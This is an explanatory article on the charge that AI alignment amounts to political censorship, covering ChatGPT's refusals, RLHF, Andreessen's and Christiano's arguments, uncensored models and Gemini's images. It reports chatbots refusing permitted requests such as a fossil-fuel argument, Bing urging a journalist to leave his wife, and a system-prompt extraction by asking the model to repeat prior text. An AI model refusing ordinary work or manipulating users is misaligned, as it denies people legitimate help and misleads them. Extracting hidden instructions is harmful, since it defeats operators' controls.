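# The claim that AI alignment is censorship

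## Late 2022 to mid-2023: ChatGPT's refusals and the first charges of "woke AI"

Since late 2022, commentators and investors on the American right have argued that AI companies censor their chatbots for political ends, and that "alignment" is a polite name for it. The charge began with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, users were posting screenshots of requests it had refused, including one for an argument in favor of burning more oil and gas and, later, one for a poem praising Donald Trump. By 2026, the dispute had reached US procurement rules. It conflates three questions: whether chatbots lean politically, who should decide what they say, and whether engineers can make advanced AI do what they intend.

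The third and oldest question is intent alignment, the technical problem of building AI that tries to do what its designer or operator wants. Researchers who worry that AI could threaten human survival mostly mean this by "alignment". A system aligned in this sense could serve any politics its operator liked.

Companies also used "alignment" for what this account calls safety tuning, the later training that shapes what a chatbot declines to do and how it answers. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a post about complaints of political bias in ChatGPT, listed better methods for "aligning AI systems with human values" among the company's top priorities. A reader of the post could reasonably conclude that alignment meant deciding which opinions a chatbot may voice.

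### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Engineers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning, along with the biases and abusive language of the people who wrote the text. In *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"*, an essay for a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, Levin (2023) wrote that a company releasing a model in this state might find it producing racial invective, sexual propositions to minors, and advice to drink bleach for a stomach ache.

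The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

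This procedure can produce a refusal that nobody wrote down as a rule. In an invented example, raters judge 50 pairs of answers to requests about Trump, each containing a full answer and a polite refusal. Because web text about Trump is heated, the full answer contains insults in 40 pairs, and the raters choose the refusal in those. For Joe Biden, that happens in only 5 of 50 pairs. A crude reward model that uses only the name will then score a refusal about Trump above an answer by ln(40/10), or about 1.4, and a refusal about Biden below an answer by ln(45/5), or about 2.2. If a user then asks for an admiring poem, which would contain no insults, the chatbot refuses for Trump and complies for Biden because of the name alone. Real reward models use the whole text, so the effect would be weaker and less consistent.

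An article on the news site Semafor, *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump*, offered roughly this account as one possible explanation of a real case. Levin went further and suggested that far-right writing online mixes slurs with praise of Trump and links to mainstream conservative sites, while far-left writing is more guarded, so training against hate speech also affects ordinary conservative views. This mechanism is plausible but remains a conjecture. Part of Levin's evidence was an exchange in which ChatGPT's stated reason for a refusal was that Trump was "widely associated with hate speech", but a chatbot's account of its own training is generated like the rest of its text, so it is weak evidence.

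Raters work partly from a refusal policy, the company's rules on which requests the chatbot should decline. OpenAI published part of its policy in February 2023, and The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* includes the passage on "culture war" topics. The chatbot should generally comply when asked to write an argument for a position, unless the request was "inflammatory or dangerous", which OpenAI defined as promoting ideas or crimes that had led to massive loss of life. It should not side with a political party or judge one group as good or bad. These rules cover categories of requests, and OpenAI explained that it could not foresee every request and that the model generalises from the raters' verdicts on a range of examples.

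The last layer is the system prompt, standing instructions from the company that the model reads before the user's message. Conitzer and Leben report that Leben extracted one from ChatGPT in December 2023 by asking it to repeat all the words above. The instructions told the model to reply in a sentence or two in the phone app, avoid emojis unless a user asked for them, and vary the descent of people in generated images. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, while changing behavior learned through RLHF takes further training. A user who meets a refusal cannot tell which layer it came from.

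### The screenshots

The word "censorship" appeared in this debate before "woke" did. On December 3, 2022, three days after ChatGPT's launch, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and "AI censorship" were all the same thing. Global Nerdy's *Marc Andreessen’s bad AI take* includes a screenshot of the post. Andreessen later argued this at length in an essay.

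Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that users coaxed racist and sexist answers out of the company's tools and then took offence at them. On December 16, Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, replied that training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie" was a deadly danger (Prakash, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*). Musk's post conflated two problems that engineers treat separately. Language models of the time did state falsehoods with confidence, but, as TIME's *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* points out, that fault had little to do with the effort to stop them from producing slurs.

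The first widely shared refusal on a policy question came a week later. Alex Epstein, who wrote a book defending fossil fuels, had asked ChatGPT for a ten-paragraph argument for using more of them to increase human happiness. ChatGPT declined, and Epstein posted the result on December 23, remarking that it used to offer such arguments. Retests gave inconsistent results. Fox News had put the question to ChatGPT in December and received ten benefits of fossil fuels, but when it asked again in early 2023, ChatGPT refused and recommended wind and solar power. A writer at the blog Chicago Boyz tried Epstein's exact wording within days of his post and got a decent essay, then tried again some weeks later and got the refusal. The blog's *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels* reports that the writer then asked what the best argument would be if somebody else were to make one, and ChatGPT listed ten points.

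Altman replied to Epstein that the refusal was "unintended". The published rules support this, because they use the same request as an example: asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the chatbot should comply "without qualifiers". The rules dated from July 2022, and OpenAI updated them that December, as Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’*. The refusal therefore broke OpenAI's written policy. ChatGPT was still breaking it, more mildly, after the rules were published. Boucher (2023), in *Response to OpenAI’s How AI Systems Should Behave, Who Gets to Decide*, repeated the test in February 2023 and got the arguments, along with warnings about pollution and climate change.

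In January 2023, Nate Hochman's *ChatGPT Goes Woke*, in the conservative magazine National Review, turned scattered complaints into a general accusation. Hochman gave ChatGPT pairs of prompts. It wrote a story in which Hillary Clinton beat Trump, but refused to write one in which Trump beat Biden in 2020, heading its refusal "False Election Narrative Prohibited". It rejected the claim that voter fraud cost Trump the election, but wrote at length in support of the claim that voter suppression cost Stacey Abrams the governorship of Georgia in 2018. It would write about Trump's corruption but not Biden's. Hochman was objecting to a double standard, not defending the right-wing claims in these prompts, some of which he called conspiracy theories.

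Pairing prompts is the right way to show a double standard, but Hochman reported one run of each. On January 22, a lawyer who blogs as Patterico reran two of the pairs. In *Is ChatGPT Woke?*, Patterico (2023) reported that he used Hochman's own wording for the corruption stories and got the same refusal for both men. ChatGPT also refused to write stories about Trump winning in 2020 and Clinton winning in 2016. Patterico allowed that OpenAI might have changed the system after the article appeared. Chance could also explain the different results, since a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time.

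The poem is the best-documented case. At the start of February, a user posted that ChatGPT would not write a poem about Trump's positive attributes but had written one about Biden's. The post drew 29 million views, by Semafor's count, and Musk called the matter "a serious concern". Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* confirmed the difference with a similar prompt, and also confirmed the fossil-fuel refusal. It could not reproduce the Daily Mail's report that ChatGPT defined a woman by gender identity. When Fox asked, ChatGPT disclaimed any opinion and then defined a woman as "an adult human female". *The politics of AI*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reproduced the difference between the Trump and Biden poems in mid-April and reported that it had gone by early May, about three months after the original post. Levin, testing in June, found that ChatGPT would "happily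 wax lyrical about Trump".

The most quoted exchange of that winter is also among the weakest as evidence. Aaron Sibarium, a reporter for the Washington Free Beacon, posted in February that ChatGPT would not approve of saying a racial slur even when nothing else could stop a nuclear bomb from killing millions. Musk's one-word reply was "Concerning." Prakash and The Daily Beast's *Why Woke Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* both reported the exchange from the post, without retesting it. Even if ChatGPT gave the same answer every time, it would show that the model had learned an absolute aversion to slurs and applied it where no sensible person would. Such overreach is a known fault of training by example and is little evidence of party politics. Still, OpenAI evidently took such questions seriously. Its later documentation includes a similar one about whether it would be acceptable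 to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, which The Verge noted with some scorn.

### How the label spread

Critics took the word "woke" from Musk's post and a body of examples from National Review. USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) traced the accusation to the magazine, as did a rebuttal from the left, Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone 'Woke'*. Vice complained that experts had warned for years about machine-learning systems biased against minorities, but conservatives had noticed bias only when it seemed to affect them. Hochman replied in National Review (2023) that his critics had conceded the point, because they agreed that engineers were blocking some outputs and merely approved of the choice. He contrasted ChatGPT's flat statement that transgender women are women with a May 2022 Pew poll in which 60 percent of Americans said that sex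 assigned at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman. Hochman accepted that no system could be neutral on values, and asked for an open, democratic discussion about which values to encode. His argument about who should decide would hold even if every screenshot of ChatGPT's answers were a fluke.

By February 2023 the phrase "woke AI" had become a campaign theme. Christopher Rufo, the activist who had led campaigns against critical race theory, brought it to the attention of his half a million Twitter followers, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Flux's *Right-wing figures are reusing their bogus complaints about the media* (2023). Flux saw this as a repeat of earlier pressure on newspapers and Facebook. On February 28 Musk posted a meme in which "Based AI" scares off "Woke AI", as reports emerged that he was recruiting researchers for a rival company. Conservatives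 used "based" as a counter to "woke", as Daniel explained in *‘Woke’ vs. ‘based’* (2023).

Republicans had spent years accusing social media platforms' trust and safety teams, the staff who moderate content, of suppressing conservative posts, so the comparison with chatbots came easily. It fits only in part. In both cases a company writes rules about acceptable content and hires people to apply them, but a moderator takes down a particular person's post, while RLHF shifts a model's tendencies across millions of possible answers, most of which no one at the company has read.

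### OpenAI's explanation

People who worked at OpenAI told Semafor that since the launch they had noticed a category of "refusals" where the model should have answered, and that they could not work out why. Semafor also heard that OpenAI had never made a rule or run a round of training to avoid discussion of Trump. Altman publicly admitted "shortcomings around bias" and said that making the default settings more neutral was "harder than it sounds".

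OpenAI gave a fuller statement on February 16, in its post on how AI systems should behave. It said its work was more like training a dog than ordinary programming, and acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have answered and answered requests it should have refused. The company had told its reviewers not to favour any political group, and it called biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". It promised clearer instructions to reviewers, a version of ChatGPT that users could customise "within broad bounds", and ways for the public to influence both the defaults and the outer limits. It conceded that setting all the limits alone would break a commitment in its charter to avoid undue concentration of power.

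Semafor had separated two allegations: that employees deliberately installed guardrails on political topics, and that they programmed the answers to lean left. The critics were partly right about the first. OpenAI did have rules about political content, and its list of inappropriate material included "content attempting to influence the political process". Reviewers who applied that rule strictly might well mark down a poem praising a politician. But the rule would apply equally to Biden and Trump, so it could explain a refusal but not why the two were treated differently. No evidence emerged that employees intended the answers to lean left, and the fossil-fuel case is evidence against it. However, OpenAI had released only part of its guidelines, so outsiders could not check the rest.

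Calling the bias "unintended" is also a weaker defence than it sounds, because a lean that nobody planned still reaches every user. Brookings thought the slant was more likely to come from the raters than from the training text, since RLHF shapes a model by the views of whoever gives the feedback. Altman said on a podcast that he worried most about the raters' bias, and agreed "one hundred percent" that a company's employees could affect a system's leanings. Later studies tested systematically whether ChatGPT had a consistent lean beyond a few famous prompts.

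### "Lobotomized" and "nerfed"

While OpenAI was defending ChatGPT, its partner Microsoft had the opposite problem. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology and launched on February 7, 2023, told a New York Times journalist that his wife did not love him and that he should be with the chatbot instead. Because the chatbot behaved most strangely in long conversations, Microsoft limited users to 50 messages a day and five per conversation. This upset some users who had enjoyed its wilder behavior, as the headline of Ars Technica's *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy* (2023) indicates. Microsoft soon raised the limits slightly, to 60 chats a day and six replies per conversation, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft’s tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good*.

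People kept using "lobotomized", along with "nerfed", a video-game word for a weapon or character that the developers have made weaker. The technical claim behind both words was that making a model polite damages its mind. Bing was a poor example of this, because a cap on conversation length doesn't change the model itself. The lobotomy metaphor soon became political as well. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten was pleased that "the woke" could never use the full power of advanced AI because they "would have to lobotomise it first". Makers of uncensored models, which are openly released systems altered so that they seldom refuse, later appealed to the same idea.

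OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of academic and professional exams, and published the results in the model's technical report in March 2023. The average score barely changed, from 73.7 percent before RLHF to 74.0 percent after. But the model became less well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it assigns an answer a probability of 80 percent. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy widened from 0.007 before RLHF to 0.074 after. Multiple-choice exams don't measure whether the model's prose had grown duller or its fiction more timid, as many users were complaining.

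That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, seemed to prove the complainers right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent, and the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52 percent to 10 percent. The share of sensitive questions GPT-4 answered also fell, from 21 percent to 5 percent. Many readers took these results as proof that OpenAI had made its model stupider.

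The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within days that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Every number in the prime test was prime, so the March version scored well by nearly always guessing "prime", and the June version scored badly by nearly always guessing "not prime". Neither was doing the arithmetic. The June programs failed because the model had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors. Chen and colleagues later reran the prime test with composite numbers mixed in and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84 percent to 51, which they attributed partly to the newer version being less willing to work step by step when asked. The drop was a real nuisance for anyone who had built a product on the March version, but nothing in the study links it to safety tuning.

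Later work suggests that safety tuning can weaken a model's reasoning, and that the extent of the loss depends on the method. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained models that could already reason at length to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer, but their reasoning scores fell. The scores fell further when the training examples were short refusals than when they included step-by-step reasoning. In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, published the same year, Yihao Xue and Baharan Mirzasoleiman responded that limiting safety training to a small set of added parameters made models comparably safe and left their reasoning largely intact. The term "lobotomy" fits safety tuning done carelessly, but it is wrong as a description of safety tuning in general.

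ChatGPT's refusals have changed a good deal since then. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its published rules so that ChatGPT could engage with more controversial topics. The company said the change gave users more control and denied any political motive, though TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* observed that people who had accused OpenAI of bias now had the power to punish it. OpenAI had published a few pages of its rules in 2023, and its *Model Spec* (2025) sets them out at length and commits the company to explaining the important ones.

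In August 2025, OpenAI made a second change, this time to how its models handle dangerous requests rather than political ones. Until then it had trained them to judge whether a request was harmful and then either answer in full or refuse outright. With GPT-5 it began training for what it calls safe completions, scoring the answer instead of the request. The training penalises content that breaks the safety policy and otherwise rewards helpfulness. Someone who asks about a dangerous pathogen may get the general biology and an explanation of why the laboratory steps were left out.

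Chatbots still refuse some political requests. In January 2023, Patterico tried and failed to reproduce the double standard Hochman had reported, then asked ChatGPT about Xi Jinping. It would not judge China's leader, although it had just condemned Hitler at some length. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published tests in which ten commercial models were asked to write pamphlets against political leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was the leader or government of a restrictive state, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*.

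## 2023 to 2024: Andreessen's argument, the question "aligned to whom?" and the replies

In June 2023, six months after posting that AI safety and "AI censorship" were the same thing, Marc Andreessen made the full argument in an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, sits on the board of Facebook's parent company and runs the venture capital firm a16z with Ben Horowitz. The firm published the essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a manifesto of almost 7,000 words. Andreessen responds to several fears about AI. He dismisses the fear that AI will kill everyone as a "category error", arguing that AI is code that people build and own, and is no more alive than a toaster. He discusses "alignment" under a separate fear, that AI will ruin society through hate speech and misinformation.

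### From "whose values?" to the "control layer"

People disagree about values, so anyone aligning AI with human values has to choose whose values to use. Andreessen expected the choice to go as it had on social media, where he had watched governments and activists press companies to suppress content. He thought they were now making the same demands of AI companies.

Andreessen conceded that any service that carries or generates speech will have restrictions, since every country outlaws some content and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. But he wrote that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". Once a company can block a slur or a false report that the pope has died, he argued, government agencies and pressure groups will demand that it block whatever else they dislike. He predicted that AI would become "the control layer for everything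 in the world", which would make the rules for AI speech far more important than those for social media. He believed that a small, partisan group drawn from America's coastal elites was writing the rules for AI.

Andreessen cites no chatbot or refusal in his case against alignment, so his argument rests on the comparison with social media. That comparison has some support. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told the House Judiciary Committee that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressured Meta to remove posts about COVID-19. Two months earlier the Supreme Court had rejected a lawsuit over such pressure because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

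Later events count against the claim of "inevitability". In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking program, and OpenAI loosened its rules on controversial topics a month later. Both changes came around Donald Trump's return to office, which fits the weaker claim that companies tighten or loosen their content rules to suit whoever has power over them.

The "control layer" prediction is the most serious part of the argument. A person who dislikes how ChatGPT responds can use another chatbot, but a patient can't easily choose the AI that a hospital uses. That doesn't mean nobody should set rules for such a system, because a model without safety tuning also has tendencies that it learned from its training text and that nobody chose.

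### Where the word came from

Andreessen also wrote that people who feared extinction had called their subject "AI safety", and that "AI alignment" was a newer term used by people worried about social harms. This is nearly the reverse of what happened. In November 2014 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote that the field should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". The next month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned about human extinction, published a research agenda in which it called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. In a later talk, MIRI's executive director said the group wanted to know how to point advanced AI "in useful directions". The talk's examples were an AI that has to fill a cauldron and a button for suspending an AI, and neither involved offensive speech.

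Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, used the term "AI control" until 2017, when a MIRI employee suggested "alignment" instead. He defined alignment in 2018 as what this account calls intent alignment, under which an AI can misunderstand an instruction or fail at a task and still count as aligned. Other researchers objected that this was too narrow, because they had used the word to include helping people work out what their values are. Andreessen's question is a stronger objection to the broader usage, because "human values" and "beneficial goals" don't specify whose values or who benefits, while Christiano's definition at least specifies an operator.

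Andreessen was right that the use of "alignment" had shifted. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as a success in "aligning" language models, and a year later it used the same word in its post about political bias. Many people outside the field first met the term in that setting. Some of those who feared extinction from AI, including MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, began calling their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name companies would not want to use for their content rules. Andreessen granted in his essay that the name was "at least clear". It remained mostly a joke on social media, and "alignment" kept both meanings.

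### "Born as censorship machines"

Andreessen had treated the two fears separately in June 2023, but he combined them again that October, when his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a single campaign against technology. The manifesto's "patron saints" included two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. In December, one of them, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that the greater danger was a few companies and governments controlling AI, and that the market would eliminate unreliable systems.

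E/acc writers came to treat the censorship charge as a reason to distrust all safety regulation. This claim is much broader than the one about chatbots, and the evidence about refusals does little to support it. California's SB 1047, which a16z opposed and the governor vetoed in September 2024, dealt with mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. A developer could have complied with it while selling a chatbot with any political slant.

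Andreessen made the charge more forcefully in December 2024, in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. By then he had given at least $4.5 million to political committees supporting Trump, according to The Free Press's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He told Weiss that AI companies had learned from social media and decided to build from the start the "censorship machine" that the platforms had taken a decade to build. UnHerd (2024) quoted him as calling the result "100% intentional" and a thousand times more dangerous than censorship on social media, "maybe a million times". MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative campaign group, reported that he also claimed some social media censors had moved into AI work.

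In 2023 Andreessen blamed outsiders for pushing companies down a slippery slope, but in 2024 he said the companies had been "born woke". As evidence, he pointed to the people at these companies who write policies and build them into the models, and to Google's pictures of a black George Washington. Companies do write such policies, but a written policy shows only what a company wanted. ChatGPT's refusal to argue for fossil fuels, for example, went against OpenAI's written policy. Andreessen also told Weiss that he had complained to a professor at an AI company about chatbots giving "patronizing moral lectures", and the professor replied that the undergraduates liked them. If that is typical, some of the lecturing came from companies' ideas of what customers wanted.

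Andreessen also explained in the interview why he feared the government as much as the companies. HotAir (2024) quoted his account of meetings at which Biden officials said the government would control AI through a few large firms, and told him not to fund AI startups. He said he left the meetings having decided to endorse Trump. This is one participant's version of private conversations, but a government that licensed two or three AI companies would have great power over what their chatbots could say.

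### Aligned to whom?

Philosophers had asked Andreessen's question before he did. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, discussed it in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel pointed out that an AI could follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, and that these can conflict. Someone may want cigarettes, for example, even though smoking is bad for their health. Aligning an AI with a whole society is harder, because people hold different moral beliefs and no one has a way to prove which are true. Gabriel concluded that designers should look for principles that people who disagree could all accept as fair, rather than for the correct morality. They could start from what different moral traditions already share, such as a core of human rights. They could also ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in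 society, or combine people's views by voting or some other procedure.

Andreessen's concession about child pornography and incitement uses Gabriel's first kind of argument, that a restriction is legitimate because nearly everyone agrees with it. The two disagree about topics without that consensus, such as transgender identity or immigration, where Andreessen saw an elite imposing its views and Gabriel saw a need for a fair procedure.

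OpenAI's researchers had also discussed the problem openly, in a section of their 2022 InstructGPT paper titled "Who are we aligning to?" The answer was about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. They followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written and worked on requests that came largely from OpenAI's customers. The raters don't fit Andreessen's picture of coastal elites very well, but a small group that no public had chosen did set the defaults for a product that many millions of people would use.

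RLHF can also magnify a majority's preference. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A on a contested question and 40 percent prefer answer B. A reward model of the kind described earlier will score A above B by ln(60/40), or about 0.4, which records the split accurately. In the ideal case, RLHF then multiplies the original model's odds of A over B by (60/40)^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from that model. If the original model gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the chatbot gives answer A 98 percent of the time, even though no one set out to suppress answer B.

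Real training is messier, but Taylor Sorensen and colleagues found signs of such narrowing in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). On survey questions, several models matched the spread of human opinion less well after alignment training than before. The paper describes other targets for developers. A chatbot might present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective the user chooses, or give answers in the proportions found in a population. These targets conflict in practice, since a chatbot that reproduces public opinion will also reproduce popular mistakes.

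On the right, people who asked "aligned to whom?" drew different conclusions. Nate Hochman of National Review wanted a democratic discussion of which values to encode. Andreessen mainly wanted the "thought police" kept away from AI. The makers of uncensored models thought each user should decide.

### The uncensored models

In May 2023 Eric Hartford, a software engineer, released versions of open models that seldom refused requests, and defended them in a blog post called "Uncensored Models". He argued that American popular culture is not the only culture, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. He also said that refusals got in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with evil characters. He argued that a program running on someone's own computer should not decide whether to answer its owner's questions, just as a knife does not decide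 what to cut. He still accepted some forms of alignment, and proposed "composable alignment", in which developers start from a model without built-in refusals and each group adds the values it wants.

Hartford used "alignment" to mean safety tuning. He wanted a model that does what its operator wants, so in Christiano's sense of the word he was asking for more alignment.

Critics worried mostly about other people's safety. Owning a tool doesn't give someone the right to hurt others with it, and a company can't recall an openly released model or see how people use it. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The New York Times that July that the concern was legitimate because these chatbots would say anything. Later that year, Anjali Gopal and colleagues had volunteers pose as attackers and ask two versions of Meta's Llama 2 for help obtaining a pandemic virus.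 The standard version mostly refused, while an uncensored one gave some volunteers nearly all the key information. The study had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it can't show how much the model added to what was already public.

An uncensored model isn't politically neutral either. Many of the models Hartford worked with had been trained on answers written by ChatGPT, and any slant in those answers could remain after the refusals were removed. The movement addressed part of the complaint by giving users more choice about what they could ask. But choosing a model's values takes further training, which few users can do themselves.

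### The safety researchers' replies

Christiano anticipated this dispute in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, published in December 2022, before the Trump poem and most of the other famous screenshots. He feared that companies would use alignment techniques to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people who found these annoying would turn against alignment itself. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10 to 20 percent, and thought it would be very bad if people confused alignment with corporate policy and this undermined efforts to prevent such a catastrophe. He argued that solving the technical problem would let each developer decide for itself whether its systems discuss politics or write sexual content.

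Christiano was unusually well placed to comment on this because he had led the 2017 research that brought RLHF to modern AI. In its best-known demonstration, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing between pairs of video clips. The method itself is politically neutral, and Elon Musk, who announced a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT in April 2023 and released Grok that November, needed similar training to give a chatbot the character he wanted.

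Readers of Christiano's post raised most of the objections that would matter later. One reported that Stability AI had removed sexual images from the training data of its image generator, and that at least one annoyed user had bought an expensive machine to retrain it. Writing five months before Hartford's post, this reader expected "censored and deliberately biased models" to drive more people to train their own. Another reader wrote that AI developers had different values from the reader's own, so an AI aligned with the developers would certainly not do what the reader wanted, while an unaligned one might. Christiano replied that people with different values can still build products one likes, and that anyone who fears AI will empower their political opponents should oppose its development rather than rely on nobody being able to control it.

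The hardest objection was that, if training costs leave only a few competitive AI companies, those companies could give their models the same ideology and gain more cultural influence than any newspaper or university has had. Christiano expected competition, law and political anger to restrain them, but allowed that a dominant political faction might push them to do it anyway. Whether those restraints hold depends on markets and politics, and work on intent alignment does nothing to strengthen them.

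Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen, answered the essay in June 2023. Patel agreed that people exaggerate the danger of misinformation, but accused Andreessen of confusing those who fear losing control of AI with the "woke" trust-and-safety people. He argued that AI is not safe just because people build and own it, since the scientists who built the Chernobyl reactor had not wanted it to melt down. The reply exposes a gap in Andreessen's case, because worrying about who controls the "control layer" assumes that somebody can control it.

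The fossil-fuel refusal counts differently under the two meanings of alignment. Critics cited it as an example of alignment, but it broke OpenAI's own policy, so by Christiano's definition it was closer to a small failure of alignment.

Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, accepted Christiano's warning but denied that work on extinction is separate from work on present-day systems. Casper argued that making recommender systems work well would require better ways to infer what people really want, and that laws against discriminatory AI could set precedents for stopping dangerous systems. Casper also thought that safety researchers had made more enemies by ignoring people who work on current harms than they would by being associated with inoffensive chatbots. Christiano answered that his research concerned very simple human preferences. Another commenter told Casper that a tool for catching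 an AI in a lie would do little for self-driving cars, which crash because of mistakes rather than deception.

Casper has the stronger argument about methods. The same training methods can make a chatbot honest, polite or partisan, so a company that gets better at one gets better at the others. Events supported Christiano's view of the politics. Andreessen attacked alignment as a code word for speech control, and a commenter on Casper's post had already warned that the technologists building AI regarded many people working on its current harms as "annoying scolds and culture warriors".

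Patel later gave the critics' question more weight. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), written during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he asked readers to imagine soldiers, police and officials replaced by AI that obeys every order. He wrote that successful intent alignment would look like this, and that whether it is frightening depends on who gives the orders. Patel thought some AIs should have a moral sense strong enough to disobey, as East German border guards did in 1989 when they refused to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall. But he wrote that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", and somebody still has to write the document that shapes the AI's character.

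Patel's answer to "aligned to whom?" ended up close to Hartford's. He thought companies should offer models with different written principles and let users pick, and that it was "very dangerous" for the government to dictate an AI's values. He feared that officials would stretch vague terms such as "mass persuasion risk" to cover a chatbot that criticized the president's tariffs. This is Andreessen's slippery slope argument applied to the state. Patel acknowledged that his answer depends on many companies staying near the front of the field, which he expects. If only one could build the most powerful systems, he would no longer accept leaving them in private hands.

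## 2023 to 2026: Gemini's images, Musk's Grok and independent tests of political slant

In February 2024, Google gave critics of "woke AI" a better example than any ChatGPT refusal. Its chatbot Gemini had been generating images of people for about three weeks when users began posting its pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) described these pictures and Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that on February 22 Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

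### How Gemini got history wrong

Image generators learn from captioned pictures on the web and tend to repeat the stereotypes in them, so a request for a chief executive may yield only white men. Companies had tried to offset this by instructing their systems to vary the people shown, and ChatGPT's system prompt of December 2023 included such an instruction. The chatbot in such products often expands a short request into a fuller description before passing it to a separate image model. Few users will mind if it adds a range of ancestries to "a doctor", but doing the same to "a German soldier in 1943" produces a historically false picture.

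In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the faulty results. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one. He did not specify whether the variation came from rewritten prompts, training or both.

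Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, went further in a memo to staff the next week, writing that some of Gemini's answers had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable". The memo covered text as well as images. Gemini's answer to one user had been that it was not possible to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Pichai promised new product guidelines, a stricter launch process and more testing. Gemini began generating images of people again in late August 2024, with a newer image model and at first only for paying users.

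Critics took the pictures as proof that Google was imposing an ideology. They were right about the default, because someone at Google had decided that generated pictures should show people of varied ancestry even when the user hadn't asked for it, and Americans disagree about such choices largely along party lines. Nobody stopped the launch, which also suggests that the people testing Gemini had the same blind spots. But nobody trying to promote diversity would have wanted pictures of Black Nazis. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* noted that other observers saw a good-faith attempt gone wrong. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told a group of developers that March that the company had not tested the feature thoroughly and didn't fully understand why its model leaned left in many cases.

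The Gemini affair supports the censorship charge better than the Trump poem did, because Google admitted it had deliberately chosen a setting with political content. But it does not show that Google meant to falsify history. The engineers wrote a rule for ordinary requests, and the system applied it to requests where they would have wanted the opposite.

### Grok and the edits to its instructions

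Musk had already proposed an alternative in April 2023, when he told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI", because OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct. He also argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, since people are an interesting part of it. His company xAI released the resulting chatbot, Grok, that November.

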